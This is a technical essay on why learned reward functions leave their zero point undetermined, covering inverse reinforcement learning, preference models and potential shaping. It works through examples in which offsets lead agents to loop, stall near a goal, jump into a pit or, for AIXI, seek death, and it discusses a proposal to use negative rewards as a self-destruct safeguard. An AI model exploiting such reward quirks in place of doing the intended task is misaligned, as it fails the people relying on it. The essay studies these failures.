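# Why learned reward functions need a reference point

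## What a reward function is and how one is learned

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent chooses actions to collect a high total of numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the world, each action or, for a chatbot, each response. A reward function that gives 3 to a clean kitchen and 1 to a dirty one describes the same preference, by the same margin of 2, as one that gives 103 and 101. Similarly, the Celsius and Kelvin scales differ only in where they place zero, so a room that warms from 20 to 22 degrees Celsius also warms by 2 kelvin, from about 293 to 295.

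A reference point is the outcome, average or quantity to which we assign the value zero, so that every other reward is measured as a difference from it. The Celsius scale uses the freezing point of water, but a reward function that a machine infers from people's choices has no reference point unless someone supplies one. An agent that only has to choose between two outcomes doesn't need one. It matters when the agent can end its task early, when it has several possible rewards to hedge between, or when a programmer combines the learned reward with a fixed penalty, because those calculations use the reward's absolute level.

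### A robot, eight cells and two routes

Researchers usually write such problems down as a Markov decision process. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent plans for. A small gridworld has all of these:

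    start   grass   grass   target
    dirt    dirt    dirt    dirt

A robot stands on the start cell and moves one cell per step. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each state and time step. A trajectory, usually written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the grid. The direct route crosses two grass cells and reaches the target in three steps, while the detour crosses four dirt cells and takes five steps.

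Features, written φ, are numbers that describe an outcome. Here each cell has three of them, which mark whether it is dirt, grass or target, and their sums along a trajectory are its feature counts: (0, 2, 1) for the direct route and (4, 0, 1) for the detour. Weights, written w, price the features. In part of their experiments Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set them at +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and +1 for the target. The reward is then linear, the product w·φ, and the total over a whole trajectory is its return. The direct route has a return of 0.6 and the detour 1.4, so this robot takes the detour. (Many authors also discount, which means that they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. That keeps endless sums finite. The gridworld needs no discount.)

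Linearity limits what a reward function can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the colour values of each cell, probably no set of weights would express what the designer wants. A linear reward can express more than it seems to, however, because the features can themselves come from a trained network. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the reward of a language model's response as linear in the output of a pre-trained network with its last layer removed.

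An episode is one run from beginning to end, and its length matters a good deal. If the run stops at the target, the direct route lasts three steps and the detour five, so episodes have variable length. If every run lasts the same number of steps whatever the robot does, the length is fixed. Papers differ on which they assume, and sometimes specify it in a footnote. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) assumes a fixed horizon. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) allows paths of different lengths because it models taxi trips, which end when the cab arrives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses terminal states to represent an ending in a process that formally runs forever. These states lead only to themselves and give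 a reward of 0 at every step. The 0 is a convention, but the agent weighs all other rewards against it.

### Learning from demonstrations

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, so researchers try to infer one from evidence about what people want. The oldest kind of evidence is a demonstration. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by describing the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

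To choose among the candidate reward functions, Ng and Russell proposed requiring the expert's total reward to exceed that of any other policy by some margin, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But human demonstrators make mistakes and care about things the features leave out, so their behaviour may not earn the highest total reward under any single reward function.

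Ziebart and colleagues dropped the demand that the demonstrator always win and used a probability instead. In their maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all available trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Its logarithm, log Z, is the normaliser. If the two routes in the gridworld were the only ones, Z would be e^0.6 + e^1.4 ≈ 5.88 and log Z about 1.77, and the model would give the detour a probability of 0.69 and the direct route 0.31. The model is called maximum-entropy because, of the many distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, it uses the one with the highest entropy. This distribution adds no preference beyond those needed to match the counts. Fitting the model means adjusting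 w until the model's average feature counts equal those in the demonstrations.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the features were the turns and the miles by road type, speed and number of lanes. On trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route.

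Other methods apply the exponential to single actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the expected return of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. The trajectory and action models can give different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each road a probability of one third, while the action model gives one half to the road that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others. Economists who study job offers or coupon use have a closely related model called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves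 that it coincides with an entropy-based form of inverse reinforcement learning when the random part of the economists' model has mean zero and unit scale.

### Comparisons, and rewards that somebody wrote down

A person who cannot demonstrate a task can often still say which of two attempts is better. The usual model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

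P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the person judging perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. The errors are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. The right-hand form contains only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. Rewards of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do 103 and 101. Multiplying both rewards does change the probability. Doubling 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 raises it to 0.98, which under this model means the person picks the option with the higher reward more consistently.

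When there are only two trajectories to choose from, the maximum-entropy formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. In language-model training, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after one step. Zhu and colleagues also model rankings of several responses as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

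The reward functions that engineers write by hand are evidence too, or so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue. In their example an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She writes a reward that says so and tries it where there is only dirt, grass and target. Then the robot meets lava. Alice never thought of lava, and an agent that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it. Inverse reward design treats what she wrote as a proxy, an observation about the reward she had in mind, made in one particular training environment. The assumption is that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour there, by her own lights:

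P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ are the weights Alice wrote, w* are the weights she meant, φ̃ are the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer she is. Inferring w* from w̃ requires summing over every proxy she might have written and solving a planning problem for each. One of the paper's approximations replaces that sum with the maximum-entropy Z, raised to the power β. The calculation then treats Alice's reward as if it were β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

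Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations, comparisons and proxy rewards can all be modeled as a person picking an option from a set. The probability of picking an option is the exponential of β times its score, divided by the sum of the same exponentials over the whole set. For a comparison, the set contains two trajectories. For a demonstration, it contains all possible trajectories, and for reward design, all the proxies the designer could have written. A trajectory's score is its return. A proxy's score is the average return, under the reward the designer intended, of the trajectories a robot with that proxy would take in the training environment. Adding the same constant to every option's score doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels from the fraction.

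### Why learning ends with many rewards

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons not to trust a single best estimate of the reward. The data are limited, and even unlimited data would leave several rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. They add that the large-scale applications of inverse reinforcement learning now in use, such as in Google Maps, generally still return a single estimate.

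The alternative is a posterior distribution. One starts from a prior, P(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any evidence, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under those weights:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) × P(w)

The two-route gridworld could have two possible rewards, equally plausible at the start. One has a weight of −0.2 on grass, as above. The other has +0.3, which makes the total reward 1.6 for the direct route and 1.4 for the detour. The detour has probability 0.69 under the first reward and 0.45 under the second, so seeing someone take it raises the posterior probability of the first reward from 0.5 to about 0.61. More data removes this kind of uncertainty, and after ten detours in ten independent trials the posterior probability is nearly 0.99.

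Suppose two rewards agree on dirt, grass and target but differ on lava, which has a weight of −10 in one and +10 in the other. Because the grid contains no lava, both rewards give every route the same return, so every demonstration has the same probability under both. The odds between the two rewards therefore stay at their prior value, however many demonstrations there are. Skalse and colleagues call a reward in this position partially identifiable. Alice's robot can't learn from the demonstrations which lava weight is correct, so to avoid lava it has to plan with both possibilities in mind.

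A posterior is usually too complicated to write out, so programs keep a finite list of samples from it, w₁, w₂ and so on. These samples are the candidate rewards. Each is a complete reward function that scores every trajectory and has its own zero.

### Three constants one might add

An offset is a constant added to a reward, and the word covers three different operations.

A per-step offset adds a constant c to the reward of every step. A trajectory of T steps gains cT, which is 3c for the direct route in the gridworld and 5c for the detour. The offset matters when the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts. In the taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues learned such an offset alongside the penalties for roads and turns. It was a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes with many short segments. If every route had contained the same number of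 segments, this penalty would have cancelled out, and no amount of driving data could have revealed it.

An offset per prompt or starting state shifts the rewards of all outcomes from that start by the same amount, which can differ between starts. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another doesn't change how any two responses to the same prompt compare. In problems with many steps, the offset can arise less visibly through what Skalse and colleagues discuss as potential shaping, which changes the rewards of individual steps but shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given start by the same amount. The offset matters when someone puts rewards for different prompts on one scale, for instance to average them or apply a single cut-off.

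The remaining kind of constant differs between candidate rewards. Adding a constant cᵢ to the return of every trajectory under candidate i doesn't change how that candidate ranks trajectories. But these constants matter in worst-case planning, where the agent chooses the option whose lowest value across the candidates is highest, because that calculation compares values from different candidates. The constants can arise unintentionally. If an engineer re-encodes the features so that every trajectory's φ moves by the same vector φ₀, the return under candidate i moves by wᵢ·φ₀, which generally differs between candidates because their weights differ.

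## Why behaviour leaves the zero of a reward undetermined

Adding the same amount to the reward of every option doesn't change how the options compare, so it doesn't change how anyone chooses between them. An observer of those choices therefore can't find out what the amount was. The proof takes about a line for each of the models described so far. It is harder to say which constants every option shares, because that depends on what the demonstrator was choosing between.

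### The constant cancels

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding c to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that gives the preference probability by e^c, which cancels. Rewards of 3 and 1 therefore give the same probability as 103 and 101. The probability of a whole dataset of independent comparisons is a product of such fractions, so even a million comparisons contain no information about c. A training program will still return specific rewards. If it penalises large squared rewards, for example, it will favour 1 and −1 over 3 and 1, because 1 and −1 have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that differs by 2. The zero then lies midway between the two responses because of the penalty, not the labellers' answers.

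The maximum-entropy model works the same way with more options. Adding c to the return of every trajectory multiplies each exponential and their sum Z by e^c, so the factor cancels when we divide by Z. In the gridworld, adding 100 turns the returns of 0.6 and 1.4 into 100.6 and 101.4 and raises log Z from 1.77 to 101.77, while the probability of the detour stays at 0.69. The factor cancels only if every trajectory gets the same c. A per-step offset doesn't cancel because it adds more to the longer detour.

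Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for inverse reward design, in which each candidate reward gets a different constant. They show that adding the same vector φ₀ to every trajectory's feature vector φ in the training environment does not change the posterior over the weights w (Proposition 1).

The proof starts with the robot that follows Alice's proxy. All its trajectories gain the same amount of reward, so it behaves as before, and its average feature counts move from φ̃ to φ̃ + φ₀. In the formula for the probability of her proxy, the numerator exp(βw·φ̃) and each term of the sum over possible proxies gain the factor exp(βw·φ₀), which cancels. In the maximum-entropy approximation, Z(w)^β gains this factor instead of the sum, and the factor cancels again.

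The two candidate rewards from the gridworld, with grass weights of −0.2 and +0.3, can serve as a check. Let the new encoding count ten extra grass cells on every run, so that φ₀ = (0, 10, 0):

| Candidate | Direct route | Detour | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −0.2, old encoding | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| Grass −0.2, new encoding | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.69 |
| Grass +0.3, old encoding | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
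| Grass +0.3, new encoding | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.45 |

The new encoding lowers every return by 2 under the first candidate and raises every return by 3 under the second. Seeing someone take the detour still raises the probability of the first candidate from 0.5 to 0.61, because dividing by Z cancels these shifts. If a program scored each candidate by exp(w·φ) alone, the two would tie on the detour under the old encoding, but under the new one the second would score e^5, or about 148, times as high because of ten grass cells that don't exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the division as a calibration, which stops a candidate from gaining support by raising the reward of all trajectories at once.

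The proof has a condition that is easy to miss. Every trajectory must move by the same φ₀. If the engineer shifts the features of every cell, a route of T cells moves by Tφ₀, and the argument holds only when all routes are equally long. (The paper also has an approximation that sums over a random sample of proxies. The proposition doesn't cover it, and the formula as printed wouldn't have the property, because one of its terms lacks the exponential. That is presumably a slip.)

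### Other changes that leave no trace

Constants belong to a larger family of changes that behaviour can't reveal. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential shaping. As an example, take a person who is either at home or at the shop, and who at each step stays or moves to the other place. Let γ be 0.9, and give the shop a potential of 10 and home a potential of 0.

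| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from home to the shop | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay at the shop | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Go from the shop to home | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

Going to the shop and staying there adds 9 to the reward at the first step and subtracts 1 at every later step. After discounting, the subtractions total 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the plan's total reward doesn't change. Going to the shop and coming straight back adds 9 and then subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its total doesn't change either. The total stays the same for every plan that starts at home and falls by 10 for every plan that starts at the shop. If all states have the same potential k, the added reward is −(1 − γ)k at every step, so a constant per-step offset is a special case of potential shaping, as long as the process never ends.

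Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Kang gives a short proof for demonstrators whose choices are noisy. Shaping changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the factor exp(−Φ(s)) cancels from the probabilities. This is the same cancellation as in the Bradley-Terry model, applied to each state separately. Kang also reports the converse, which economists knew by 2002. If two rewards lead to the same noisy policy in the same environment with the same discount factor, they differ only by potential shaping.

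Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into a formula. They assume entropy regularisation, which means that at each step the agent also collects a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, and so keeps some randomness in what it does. For an observed policy π, choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

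is the one reward function under which π is optimal and each state has the value v(s). Here E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the odd solution in which the reward of an action is λ times the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it, and this fits any policy that gives every action some probability.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one per state. In the example of the person at home and at the shop, there are four rewards and two observable probabilities, and the two remaining unknowns are the potentials of the two places.

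Further evidence can reduce these n unknowns to one. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Roughly, two environments are sufficiently different if the only shapings they have in common are constants.

Suppose one person's reward is zero for everything and another's rewards are the four numbers in the table above. At γ = 0.9, nobody can tell them apart by their choices. At γ = 0.5, the first person is still indifferent, but the second now values going to the shop and staying there at 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8. By contrast, adding 1 to every reward raises all values by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 2 at γ = 0.5, but changes no choices at either discount factor. Cao and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine this constant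 without directly observing a reward or a value in at least one state.

A known deadline can replace the second agent, since an agent with few steps left behaves much like an impatient one. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline also lets an observer recover the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final reward, and the environment offers enough variety. A bus that only alternates between two depots doesn't offer enough variety. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every reward at one depot and subtracting 10 from every reward at the other doesn't change the driver's choices.

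The scale of a reward is a separate ambiguity, since multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't move the zero. Doubling every reward makes no difference to a demonstrator who always picks the best action. When choices are noisy, an observer can determine the scale only if they know how noisy the choices are. This is because the reward and β appear in the formulas as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

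In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the ambiguity for perfectly optimal demonstrators and for two kinds of noisy ones. They also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which means that even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a robot slips on half its moves, a reward of 2 for slipping and 0 for not slipping has the same average as a reward of 1 in both cases, so the robot would make the same choices under either.

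More recently, Kang shows that, under a condition on the transitions, behaviour determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to an additive constant. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's own, is designed to separate such a reward from the potential during training. Kang shows that it succeeds only if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, the set of states is sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

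For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) describe the undetectable changes as directions in the space of weights in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ along one of these directions, and the directions are the same whatever the true weights are. In the gridworld, both routes contain one target cell, so the weight on the target could be 1 or 50 without changing behaviour. Adding 1 to the weight on dirt and 2 to the weight on grass also leaves behaviour the same, because it raises both returns by 4. The two routes determine only one combination of the three weights, the gap of 0.8 between the returns.

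Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then assume that no such directions exist, and prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Known weights give every trajectory a definite return, but they don't determine the zero. A linear reward without a constant term assigns zero to whatever has all its features at zero, and the engineer decided what that is when encoding the features. By Proposition 1, if the engineer shifted all the features, the learned weights would be the same but every return would be at a different level.

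### Choosing a representative

Since behaviour leaves a whole family of rewards, an estimator that returns one of them needs a rule for picking it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) puts many such rules into one form:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

In each state, the average of the rewards, weighted by μ, must equal a number g that the researcher specifies. If μ puts all its weight on one action and g is zero, that action gets a reward of zero. Economists call it an anchor action and often use the option of doing nothing. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The method first estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action, uses the logarithms of those frequencies as a provisional reward, and then solves one linear equation for the shaping that makes the weighted average equal g.

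Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to choose among the rewards that fit the policy. They take the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. This reward averages zero over the demonstrator's behaviour, because subtracting a nonzero average would give another reward that fits equally well and has a smaller mean square.

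A single decision shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose λ is 1 and a commuter takes the bus on 50 per cent of mornings, cycles on 30 per cent and stays at home on 20 per cent.

| Rule | Bus | Cycle | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the frequency | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Staying at home is zero | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Least squares | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.58 |

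The bus is about 0.51 better than the bicycle in every row. Whether cycling has a positive or negative reward depends entirely on the rule, and the commuter has expressed no view on it.

Kang calls the anchor action "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences over actions the model can represent. This is right for comparing policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, with the environment and discount factor fixed, the difference in value between any two policies from the same state is the same whichever of the equivalent reward functions one uses.

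The proof doesn't extend to new dynamics or a new discount factor. Suppose an estimator is fitted to the behaviour of the person in the shop table only at γ = 0.9, and sets the reward for staying put to zero in both places. It returns a reward of zero for everything, so it would predict indifference at γ = 0.5, when the person has a strong reason to go to the shop. An anchor in every state fixes n numbers, and only one of them is the harmless constant. The others are assumptions that may be false, in this example that staying at the shop is exactly as good as staying at home.

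Belomestny and colleagues write that their rule selects a representative reward but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their error bounds therefore describe how quickly an estimate approaches the least-squares reward, not how close that reward is to the demonstrator's. More demonstrations of the same kind won't show how close the two are.

A convention can contain real information if somebody has measured g. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives the example of medicine, where records show how patients fared under standard care. If those outcomes are measured on the same scale as the reward, their average in each state gives g. In one of the paper's experiments, with 20 actions, using a separate sample of outcomes produced a more accurate reward than anchor-action methods that used behaviour alone. The information about the reward's level comes from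 the outcomes, which are the direct observation that Cao and colleagues asked for.

### Evidence that would fix an offset

Data can fix an offset c only if a different offset would have made the observed behaviour more or less likely. Otherwise the odds between different values of c stay at their prior value, as they did for the two lava weights. Fixing c therefore requires a choice in which the offset favours one of the options.

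Choices between options of unequal length are enough to identify a constant c added to the reward at each step. Setting c = −1 lowers the return of the three-step direct route from 0.6 to −2.4 and that of the five-step detour from 1.4 to −3.6, so the probability of taking the detour drops from 0.69 to 0.23. If someone takes the detour on seven trips out of ten, those choices are about 137 times more probable under c = 0 than under c = −1.

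The same reasoning applies when a person compares two recorded attempts of different lengths, if they judge the totals. If they judge the average quality per step instead, c cancels again. The calculation also assumes that the weights on dirt, grass and target are known. If they aren't, subtracting 1 per step is the same as lowering all three weights by 1, so there is no separate offset to find.

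What counts as evidence also depends on the model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes risk-neutral demonstrators, while people often aren't risk-neutral. Someone who gambles to avoid a loss but plays safe with a gain would choose differently if every outcome moved from above zero to below it. Their choices would contain evidence about where their zero lies, but a model that assumes risk neutrality cannot use it.

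A choice to stop is more direct evidence. Suppose a taxi driver can go home after any trip, that going home has a reward of 0, and that the driver looks only one trip ahead. If another trip has a reward of 3, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of about 0.05 that the driver goes home. If it has a reward of 103, the probability is about e^−103, so seeing the driver stop on a single evening practically rules out a reward of 103. Comparisons between trips could not separate these two rewards. But the observer had to assume that going home has a reward of 0. If its reward is 100, a trip with a reward of 103 fits the driver's behaviour just as well as a trip with a reward of 3 does when going home has a reward of 0. The driver's choice shows how much better another trip is than going home, but it fixes the zero only if the observer has already set the reward of going home to 0.

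## How an offset changes behaviour when episodes can end

An observer could work out from a taxi driver's decision to stop for the night how much better or worse another trip was than going home. An agent that acts on a learned reward has to make the same comparison whenever it can end its task. The result depends on the level of the reward, which observed behaviour often doesn't determine. Suppose for now that the agent has a single reward function and is certain of it, so that we need to consider only the effect of a per-step offset c.

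Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return of a T-step trajectory by cT, so the offset doesn't change which plan is best when every episode has the same length. The same is true when the process never ends and the agent discounts by γ, because every return then rises by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Episode length can also vary, as long as the agent can't influence it. If a coin toss after each step decides whether the episode continues, every plan has the same expected number of steps, so the offset raises every plan's expected return by the same amount.

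When the agent does have influence, a positive c pays it for staying in the episode and a negative c charges it for staying.

### A goal, a pit and ten steps

Suppose an agent has at most ten steps and commits to one of three plans at the start. It can go to a goal two steps away, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. It can go to a pit one step away, which gives a reward of −3 and also ends the episode. Or it can wander until the step limit, which gives no reward. In addition to these rewards, the agent receives an offset c at every step.

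| Plan | Steps | Return | Return if c continues after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 2 | 5 + 2c | 5 + 10c |
| Jump into the pit | 1 | −3 + c | −3 + 10c |
| Wander | 10 | 10c | 10c |

Without an offset, the agent goes to the goal. It still does at c = 0.5, when the goal yields 6 and wandering yields 5. At c = 1, the goal yields 7 and wandering yields 10, so the agent wanders until time runs out. The switch happens at c = 0.625, where the two returns, 5 + 2c and 10c, are equal. A large negative offset makes the agent end the episode as soon as it can. For every c below −8, it jumps into the pit. At c = −10, for example, the pit yields −13, the goal −15 and wandering −100.

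In general, a short plan with return R₁ and length T₁ and a long plan with return R₂ and length T₂ change places at

c = (R₁ − R₂) / (T₂ − T₁)

The more the episodes differ in length, the smaller the offset needed to reverse the choice. With a limit of 100 steps instead of ten, the agent wanders once c exceeds 0.051. If the goal is ten steps away instead of two, the agent prefers the pit once c falls below −0.89. Discounting doesn't help much. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, the agent wanders forever once c exceeds 5(1 − γ)/γ, which is also about 0.051.

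Even 0.625 makes the example look safer than it is, because the three plans omit a better one. An agent that can observe the current time step can wander near the goal for eight steps and then enter it, for a return of 5 + 10c. This is better than going straight to the goal for any positive c. Someone who only checked whether the agent reached the goal wouldn't notice the problem.

The last column of the table shows the fix. After the goal or the pit, the agent moves to an absorbing state, which it can't leave, and keeps receiving c there until step 10. Every plan now gains 10c, so the agent goes to the goal whatever c is. The usual convention instead gives a reward of 0 after the end. Under that convention, adding 1 to every step before the end has the same effect on the agent's choice as subtracting 1 from every step after it. Going straight to the goal then loses 1 on each of eight steps,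 for a total of 5 − 8 = −3, and wandering loses nothing. The reference point in such a task is therefore having stopped.

### Death and the range of rewards

The most drastic way an episode can end is with the agent's death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this case for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculations that define it. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than one. If there are two possible observations with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 belongs to no observation. The paper interprets this shortfall as the probability of death, since an agent that receives no further observation can't act again.

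Expected reward is a sum over observations, so the missing 0.2 adds nothing to it. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though the reward function doesn't specify that 0. They also consider an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. The agent avoids this action if no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, but takes it if all rewards are negative. AIXI's rewards normally range from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the range to −1 to 0 and makes death the best possible outcome.

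This problem can arise whenever an ending's value stays at 0 while the other rewards shift, as in the goal and pit example, which uses ordinary probabilities. Martin and colleagues treat it as peculiar to agents whose probabilities can sum to less than one, because in the standard setting shifting all rewards doesn't change the agent's preferences. An engineer can repair AIXI in the same way, by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the rest.

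Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest using this effect for safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to find a way, which might stop it before it became dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Another of their results seems to me to count against the proposal, or at least complicate it. An agent that learns about its environment never observes its own death, so each risky step it survives makes a safe environment look more likely. Along the path it takes, AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

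### Survival and termination bias

Martin and colleagues shift the reward range on purpose. In imitation learning, a similar shift can come from an engineer's choice of formula. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a classifier, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D, and researchers use several formulas for it:

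| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give the highest reward to the action that looks most like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is never negative, so each further step adds to the agent's total reward, while log D is never positive, so each further step subtracts from it. Before the classifier has learned anything, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is only an offset, which is 0.69 for −log(1 − D), −0.69 for log D and 0 for the third formula. Once the classifier has learned something, the formulas differ by more than a constant.

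Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that GAIL and related methods implicitly give a reward of 0 after the end of an episode. They illustrate the consequence with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so D is 1/2 and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69. The step into the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back earns about 0, because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the route with the detour 2.44. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two rewards, which are base-10 logarithms. The comparison comes out the same.)

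Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that even a perfect classifier wouldn't prevent this. Let it pay R for every expert action and 0 for every other action. At the last step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also alternate for ever between a wrong action and an expert action, which from that point on is worth

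γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing once γ reaches 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is worth almost 50R.

Both groups tested a classifier that learns nothing. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output D at 0.5, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's reward, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from its demonstrations.

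The same formula did badly when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the arm 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality, and it failed completely. The arm learned quickly when they added an absorbing end state and let the classifier score that state like any other. Any offset in the formula then also applies after the end, as in the last column of the goal and pit table.

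Jena and colleagues object that this remedy treats all endings alike. They compared the rewards in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends it, and the agent should have opened the red one first. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs, and the table gives their success rates:

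| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
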